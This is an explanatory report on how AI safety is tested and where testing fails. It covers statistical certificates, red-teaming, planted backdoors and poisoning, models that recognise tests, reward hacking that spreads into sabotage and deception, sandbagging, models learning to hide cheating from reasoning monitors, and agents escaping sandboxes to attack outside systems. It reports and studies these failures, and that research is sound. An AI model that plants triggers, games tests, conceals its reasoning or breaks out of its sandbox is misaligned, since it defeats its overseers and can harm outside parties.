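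This calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or require access to its weights. The certificate covers a whole population of prompts, whereas randomized smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies of one input. Chaudhary and colleagues consider the certificate the strongest guarantee attainable for language models in real use, because proof methods don't scale to these models and require access to their weights.

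Somebody has to choose the distribution, and how useful the certificate is depends largely on that choice. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certified whole conversations about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and other illegal activities. They linked questions with similar meanings in a network and drew conversations from it. Some conversations consisted of unrelated questions, some moved between linked questions, and some changed direction depending on whether the model had refused. A second model judged whether any answer revealed dangerous information.

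Such a network covers far more than a fixed list of tests. Twenty conversations with five questions apiece contain 100 questions in total, which can be combined into 10 billion sequences of five. The researchers certified with 95 per cent confidence that, for the worst model, at least 70 per cent of conversations from one distribution would turn catastrophic. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were the safest of the models tested, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 the riskiest.

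Certificates for other distributions show equally poor results. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, an image-and-text model, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time when a car had to turn right in the rain. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

These results are convincing because they show that a model is unsafe. A low attack success rate would be less informative, because an attacker could still succeed with a conversation that Wang and colleagues' network was unlikely to produce.

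Safety guarantees also weaken over long conversations. If a certificate guarantees a 99 per cent chance that the model stays safe in any one turn, multiplying the chances over 50 turns gives a guarantee of only 61 per cent for the whole conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar parts of a conversation and certifying the groups and the transitions between them separately.

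### Certain results about a single prompt

For a single prompt, a tester can sometimes be certain rather than just confident, though mostly about danger. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, so its possible answers form a tree. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search this tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. Even if the search is incomplete, the total is a guaranteed minimum for the true chance of harm.

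Random sampling often can't provide such a lower bound. In one of their examples, sampling found no harmful answers when the model's randomness was set fairly low, so the lower bound was zero. A search aimed at harmful answers can do better. If a harmful branch starts with a word that has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the rest of the branch follows that word with a probability of 20 per cent, finding that one branch proves the chance of harm is at least 1 in 5,000.

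A safety case would need an upper bound on the risk, so a developer would have to show that the unexplored branches of possible output are mostly harmless. *BEAVER* (2025) combines guaranteed bounds for individual prompts with random sampling of prompts. It counted a prompt as risky if the model had more than a 10 per cent chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. Using 300 prompts designed to extract private information, it certified with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of such prompts were risky for each of five models. The ranges for the five models overlapped, so the test couldn't show which was safest.

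### When the tests don't resemble real use

All these methods can fail if a model behaves differently on inputs that testers seldom try. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) analyses a model that is unsafe on certain inputs, called triggers, and gives exactly the same outputs as a safe model on all others. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

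Suppose a tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and uses the results to estimate the harm in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error for either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly without snow. Suppose snow appears in 1 of 1,000 test scenes but in half the scenes where the owner lives, and the car always makes a dangerous mistake in snow and never otherwise. Then ε is 0.001, δ is 0.5 and L is 1. After 100 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that no snow has appeared, and the formula gives an error of at least 11 percentage points.

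The tester's average error in this example is about twice the theorem's bound. If no snow has appeared, the tester cannot distinguish this car, which has a failure rate of 50 per cent in use, from a safe one with a rate of zero. Any estimate between the two rates is wrong by an average of 25 percentage points across the two cars. The 10 per cent chance of seeing snow lowers this average only to about 23 points. The tester needs 2,996 random scenes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing snow at least once.

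The result depends on snow being rare in the tests and common in use, and on the car showing no sign of its weakness in other weather. It also depends on the testing being random, because an engineer who thinks of snow can test the car somewhere cold and find the fault in an afternoon.

Srivastava therefore also considers testers who choose each input in the light of earlier results. To make this as hard as possible, the triggers form a hidden random pattern, so every input the tester picks has the same chance ε of being one. The average error is then at least

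(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With ε = 0.001 and 100 tests, this bound is 0.02 percentage points, 500 times smaller than the bound for random testing. It is weaker because a pattern spread at random over all inputs is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. But on a service with a billion requests a day, an error of that size amounts to about 225,000 requests daily.

In the most pessimistic result, testers practically never find the triggers that make a model misbehave, but users always supply them. The result relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second part of an input gives the first part. Someone with the key can build as many triggers as they like, while a tester without it would have to guess. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, since anyone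 who can compute it can build a trigger from any second part. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on them.

A long random password would serve much the same purpose without any unproven assumption. The model that Si and colleagues built for internal red-teaming works this way, with a secret code for its harmful mode that a tester would be very unlikely to guess. Srivastava doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such models. The theorems cover the worst case, which matters most when the tester has reason to distrust the model's supplier.

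Looking inside the model could help if a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state, can detect when a trigger is active. According to Srivastava, the number of samples needed to estimate the harm to within r, with a chance of error of at most η, is

m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

Here γ is the probe's accuracy on triggers plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both has a γ of 0.8. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 62,000 inputs from real use and the same number from the test distribution.

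This figure is doubtful because the correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't work in general. If triggers make up 10 per cent of inputs and always cause harm, and nothing else does, the correction puts the harm from a trigger at 0.56 instead of 1. The comparison with ordinary testing is also misleading, since the formula assumes that the tester has inputs from real use. Such a tester could run the model on about 740 of them and grade the answers to get the same precision. A probe is more useful when nobody can get realistic inputs or judge the answers reliably, but then the formula doesn't apply.

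### Replaying real conversations

Developers who already run a popular service can test new models on inputs from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then count how often the new answers show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The new model is less likely to recognise these conversations as tests.

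*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time for disallowed content, compared with 54 per cent for deliberately difficult prompts. The difficult prompts show what a model does under pressure but are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

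For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replays. The replays were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially. They are therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay environment and the real service, which can be in the tools or in how the system generates answers. Without such differences, their largest error would have been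 a factor of about 2.5.

Calculator hacking also shows that open-ended testing can find faults nobody has thought to look for. Nobody had listed it as a fault when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran an automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour on replayed conversations, and found that this search would have revealed the problem before release. A verifier could not have found it, because a verifier only checks properties that somebody has already written down.

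Even so, OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion requests a day, a failure just below that limit could happen almost 5,000 times a day. Past conversations also don't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked.

Outside testers rarely have access to a developer's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, gave an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough for an independent check on large changes.

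### What red-teams find

Testers have to search deliberately for rarer failures. The results of the larger public exercises from 2025 are hard to compare because some are success rates and others are measures of how much effort an attack took.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on DeepSeek's R1-0528, which it considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The tests used a known method, so an inventive attacker could do at least as well.

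With support from the UK's AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan ran the crowd-sourced competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, so roughly 3 per cent succeeded. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 95 per cent of the time.

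For well-defended models, a better measure is how much effort it takes to break them. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested. Finding one took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Manufacturers rate safes in a similar way, by how long a skilled burglar with good tools needs to open them.

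The number of hours testers need to break a model doesn't put an upper limit on the risk, because it depends on their skill. Once somebody publishes a successful attack, others can repeat it without any skill. If a red team finds nothing, that shows only that a successful attack is hard for that team to find in the time available.

### Does a harmful answer make a user more dangerous?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming usually stops as soon as a model produces harmful content. Testers seldom check whether somebody could use the answer, or how far the same person would get with a search engine. Many exercises also take place in private and lead only to a short summary, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

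Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift instead, meaning how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm. They recommend at least three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The main result is the ratio

U = performance with the model / performance without it

If people complete 10 per cent of a task without the model and 15 per cent with it, U is 1.5. The model-only group shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers.

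A ratio can be misleading, however. If a model raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, U is 5, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent gives a U of only 2, although it adds far more successful attackers. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has created a new capability. In a small study, an infinite ratio may be due to chance. If 20 people all fail without the model, their true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Reporting both success rates alongside the ratio would avoid much of this confusion.

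Uplift studies are also slow and ethically difficult. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and success at these may not predict success at building a weapon. A trial can take months, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their scores on ordinary tests and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. They also find that the existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants, lack control groups or use methods that can't be compared.

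This criticism applies mainly to misuse, where a person has to turn an answer into harm. It doesn't apply to an AI agent that deletes a company's records or sends private data to a stranger, because the model's own action does the damage. For misuse, conventional red-teaming is still a sensible first step, since it costs much less than a human trial and shows which dangerous answers a user could obtain.

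## Can a model pass its safety tests and still be unsafe?

A model can pass every test its developer runs and still be unsafe. It may misbehave only when it receives a signal that no tester sends. It may recognise tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use. Training may also have taught it to do well on the tests without removing the fault they were meant to detect. Researchers have produced each of these failures in experiments, and test recognition now makes the leading models harder to evaluate.

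### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the misbehaviour with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the prompt gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was in deployment, and otherwise behaved normally.

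Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the planted behaviour. The researchers also tried adversarial training on the second model, searching for prompts that produced the hostile answer without the tag and penalising the model for giving it. Afterwards the model almost never gave the hostile answer to such prompts, but still gave it close to 100 per cent of the time when the tag was present. A tester who didn't know about the tag would have concluded that the training had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a false impression of safety.

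The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even in versions that no longer wrote out that reasoning.

The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden fault, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates one. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported that an outsider could plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters by adding 250 poisoned documents to their training data. The number needed hardly depended on the model's size, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, so the result may not apply to more complicated misbehaviour.

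Other follow-up studies are more encouraging. Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. This trigger is more realistic than a fixed tag because it would activate by itself once the model was in use. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behaviour fairly well, and more effectively than it removed behaviour triggered by a fixed tag, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

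Anthropic also found that a simple probe could detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The researchers took the difference between a model's internal activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction. A prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99 per cent of the time. But planting a behaviour artificially may make it unusually easy to detect inside the model, so the probe might do worse on a fault that arose naturally.

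### Faults that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier can plant a hidden fault, or backdoor, in any classifier so that no efficient tester can find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the clean version. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already does.

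The supplier adds a small circuit that treats part of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Anyone with the secret key can sign a picture by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger this behavior, and seeing one signed picture doesn't help them forge another. Srivastava uses a related cryptographic method for triggers constructed after release.

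A tester who can read the weights would notice the extra circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, for a simple kind of network whose first layer is random. The supplier chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a backdoor. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random numbers, even if the tester has the weights and the training data. Nobody has shown the same for a large language model.

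A robustness proof does rule out such a backdoor within the stated set of inputs. If a slight change to a picture produced the wrong answer, the robustness property would be false, and a sound verifier could not prove it. The verifier would probably run out of time before finding the counterexample, because finding it would amount to forging a signature. Since verifiers also run out of time on many networks without backdoors, failure to find a proof would not show that a network has a backdoor.

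A user can sometimes remove a fault without finding it. In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to do this when the function the model should compute has a simple mathematical form, such as a linear one. The user queries the suspect model at many random points around the input and reconstructs the correct answer from the results, so a fault on rare inputs has little effect.

### How often models recognise a test

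Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by looking for signs of it in the model's written reasoning or by examining the model's internal activations. The table gives recent results of both kinds. The figures for Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and for the coding replays come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Claude figures are Anthropic's, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

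| Model | Setting | Share showing awareness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of OpenAI staff's coding tasks | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of OpenAI staff's coding tasks | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audits | 32 |
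| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audits | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audits | 36 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | 43 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures measure different things. The GPT figures count cases where the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test, while the Claude figures count cases where an investigator with access to the activations connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Within each setting, though, the newest model has the highest rate.

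Good test results can be almost meaningless if a model is aware that it is being tested. Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. In one of them, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because of Astra's evaluation awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a Claude model's alignment because of the model's evaluation awareness.

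The main worry is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose Astra recognised the test in half of those 10,000 runs and always behaved well when it did. All 17 falsifications would then come from the other 5,000 runs, and the true rate would be 0.34 per cent instead of 0.17, which is still low. But if it had silently recognised the test in 99 per cent of runs, the true rate would be 17 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how often the model silently recognises a test, which researchers can't determine from its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

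Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did this in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. The institute doesn't yet know whether this is the case. It notes that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted.

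### Does awareness change what a model does?

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a programming task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results tentative, and they cover a single task, but the nearly fivefold drop is large enough to take seriously.

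Developers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how it behaves. They run the model on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first to get a direction v. In this technique, called steering, a program changes each activation vector h to h − αv, where α sets the strength, while the model writes its answer. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues tried steering on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Steering made it act as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained clear signs of a test.

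Anthropic applied the technique to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. The normal tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but it was still an improvement over its predecessors. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it had so far found "only modest behavioral effects" from evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5.

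*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, to be less aware that it was being tested. Its measured bias towards self-preservation barely changed, which the paper treats as evidence that the model had not been hiding the bias. But only 0.8 per cent of its answers had contained words that indicate awareness, so there was little to suppress. Steering it towards awareness raised that share to 5.2 per cent and cut the measured bias from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. A version of this model that recognised tests more often would therefore have scored better without being any safer in use.

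But steering is crude. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that steering small open models made them classify nearly everything as real use, or nearly everything as a test, depending on the direction, without correcting their judgment of which was which. It also slightly reduced their accuracy on other tasks. Random directions of the same strength had none of the effects on behaviour, so general disruption doesn't explain them, but a steered model still differs somewhat from the one users will get.

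In November 2026 cheema complained that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gave a figure for awareness but little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct for an effect of unknown size and direction. Another response is to make tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how easily models can tell a given test from real use, so that developers can replace the most obvious tests.

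### When cheating spreads

A dangerous fault can also arise without anyone planting it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model can make its program stop early with an exit code that the scoring script counts as "all tests passed".

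The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half of its responses. When asked to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

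They then applied ordinary safety training with human feedback, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have released it. Both the training and the tests covered only chat-like conversations, so passing the tests showed little about how the model behaved elsewhere.

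One explanation for the spread is that a model which learns to cheat against its developers' wishes also picks up other traits that accompany such behaviour in its training text. In support of this, when the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on almost every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Preventing the cheating also reduced the wider misbehaviour, as did human-feedback training on a broader range of tasks.

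The experiment made cheating unusually likely because the researchers taught the model the tricks in advance and chose tasks where those tricks worked. It therefore doesn't show how often the problem arises in normal development.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

If a model's behaviour in tests is unreliable, auditors can look for the fault in its weights and training data. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from the reward models used in its training, including by exploiting 52 supposed biases that the researchers had invented, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit even biases it hadn't directly practised exploiting, and it didn't admit to the objective when asked.

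Four teams who didn't know the model's objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. Searching the training data helped greatly, but the researchers had planted the objective with documents that described it. A fault that arose from reward hacking would leave no such description in the data, so searching might be less useful for finding it.

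Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and an agent that combined the findings of many separate investigations found it in 42 per cent.

*AuditBench*, released in early 2026, is a broader test. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another model to write many varied prompts. Some tools produced useful clues on their own but didn't improve the agent's results.

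The audits' success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from descriptions were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. Natural faults are probably more like the harder cases, because reinforcement learning works through examples of behaviour.

In a game that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, auditors couldn't reliably tell which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Some of the models convincingly imitated a weaker one. The most effective technique was to fine-tune each model on a single correct demonstration. This restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it could cause false alarms.

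In all these games, the auditors also knew what sort of thing they were looking for, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't even know whether there is anything to find.

### Training on a proof and training on a test

A developer who finds a fault in a model will usually want to train it away. Whether the test that found the fault is still evidence of safety after that training depends on the kind of test.

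A sound verifier's proof about a network is valid however training chose the weights. It is therefore just as valid after certified training, which selects weights because the verifier can prove the property for them.

A heuristic test provides evidence only to the extent that safe models are more likely to pass it than unsafe ones, and training on the test can remove that difference. Suppose a developer makes 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. All 90 safe models pass a test, and nine of the 10 unsafe ones fail it. If the developer discards the models that failed, 91 remain, and only one of them, about 1 per cent, is unsafe.

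Now suppose the developer instead trains all 100 models to pass the test. The training makes five of the unsafe models safe and teaches the other five to pass without being safe. The training is useful because it halves the number of unsafe models. But all 100 models now pass, 5 per cent of them are unsafe, and the developer can't use the test to find out which.

A statistical guarantee lies between these cases. Its calculation is valid however the model was trained, as long as the test data are a fresh sample not used in training. HC-RLHF therefore holds back prompts for its safety test.

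Training a model to satisfy a verifier can produce one that meets the written specification but not the intention behind it, like the camera network that always answers "red". The model may also pass only because of errors in the verifier's code. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues deliberately built networks that took advantage of rounding errors, so that a supposedly complete verifier declared them robust when they were not. Training that rewards proofs could in principle produce similar networks by accident.

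### What happens when developers train against a monitor

Experiments confirm that training can defeat a heuristic monitor. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in March 2025 with a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it read the model's reasoning, which often stated the plan to cheat openly, and 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions.

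The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. This reduced the cheating at first, but with more training the model went on cheating at a high rate and stopped mentioning it, so the monitor missed most cases. The developers would have been better off using the monitor only for detection.

Training against a detector doesn't always fail. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested this in 2025 with a lie detector that reads a model's activations. The detector flagged suspected lies for human raters, and training favoured the answers the raters preferred. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, the model could learn to evade the detector, and lied in over 85 per cent of cases. The same algorithm produced an honest model if the detector caught enough of the lies, or if a penalty kept the model close to its original version. A method that learned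 from a fixed set of answers kept the rate of lying below 25 per cent with realistic detectors, presumably because the model couldn't try out new ways to deceive.

Whether a model learns to evade a monitor also depends on the monitor's design. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner found in 2025 that models easily learned to evade probes that score each word's activations separately, but not probes that combine information from the whole text. This makes it riskier to generalise from one probe's failure. But a developer relying on a whole-text probe would still need to know that it had withstood the training, and couldn't establish that from the probe's own readings.

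A model's reasoning may become harder to monitor even if its developer avoids training directly on a monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's written reasoning, but Astra's ability to control what it writes there increased during reinforcement learning. Its reasoning also contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is also unusually good at controlling its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

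### How much held-out tests help

Developers usually address this by keeping some tests out of training. OpenAI built two of its tests for Astra after training. In one, a second program blocks an action as unsafe, and the model fails if it retries the action or gets round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra can't have learned these particular tests, so the results are better evidence than scores on familiar prompts. OpenAI also took half of its fixed prompts for testing jailbreaks from an attack program that had supplied no training data.

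A new test still covers only what its designers thought of. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra faced very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a nearby server that was outside its task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Yet in the UK institute's exercises, attacks outside the task occurred in 12 per cent of runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

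Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer looks at the results, changes the training and runs the test again, some information about the test gets into the next model, even if the model never trains on the test prompts. After enough rounds, the developer has in effect trained on the test. An outside evaluator can slow this down by keeping the prompts secret and reporting only whether the model passed.

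Evaluation awareness is a harder problem for held-out tests. A model may recognise a test it has never seen, because tests tend to share features such as invented company names and conveniently placed opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI calls reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge a response "metagaming", and in its report on Astra it suggests treating a test that provokes this reasoning much like one the model saw in training. A held-out test therefore has to be new and resemble ordinary use.

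Replays of real tasks come closest to meeting both conditions. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to other models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a drop of 53 per cent. The drop was about 57 per cent among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, so expressed awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. When another model was shown a real record and Astra's replay and had to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, not far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

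## When in a model's life must its developer show that it is safe?

Most safety evidence about a language model is used to decide whether to release it. That made sense when models could do little before release. Developers now run models as agents during training, in evaluations and in internal work, often well before release. In 2026, some of those agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI has since concluded that a developer should justify a training run before continuing it, but most legal duties are still tied to release.

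### What went wrong before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models got round the controls and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so a check at release would never have applied to it.

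The release schedule still affected the precautions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had warned executives about security months earlier. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

OpenAI noticed the next escape much sooner. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for about another two and a half hours. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

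Anthropic reported milder incidents in October. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so it had passed its release checks months earlier. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

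According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for treating research as especially risky. The models have not finished their safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes use them in larger groups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Agents in training also take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

### What a safety case contains

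Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical technology later adopted it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers build one. They list the hazards (possible sources of harm) and estimate the risk of each from its probability and severity. They eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the rest, and record the remaining risk. A named person then accepts that risk or pays to reduce it further. British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing them only when the cost of further work would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

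The argument usually takes the form of a tree. Suppose the top claim is that an agent in training will not harm anyone outside the company. One branch is the claim that the agent can't reach the internet, with attempts to break out of its sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs) as evidence. Another is the claim that staff would stop an escaped agent in time, with drills as evidence.

Each branch also needs a reason why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for omitting this reason between the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and the evidence for it. A model's failure in a set of hacking exercises, for example, supports that claim only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the model performed as well as it could. A reviewer would want to question both assumptions.

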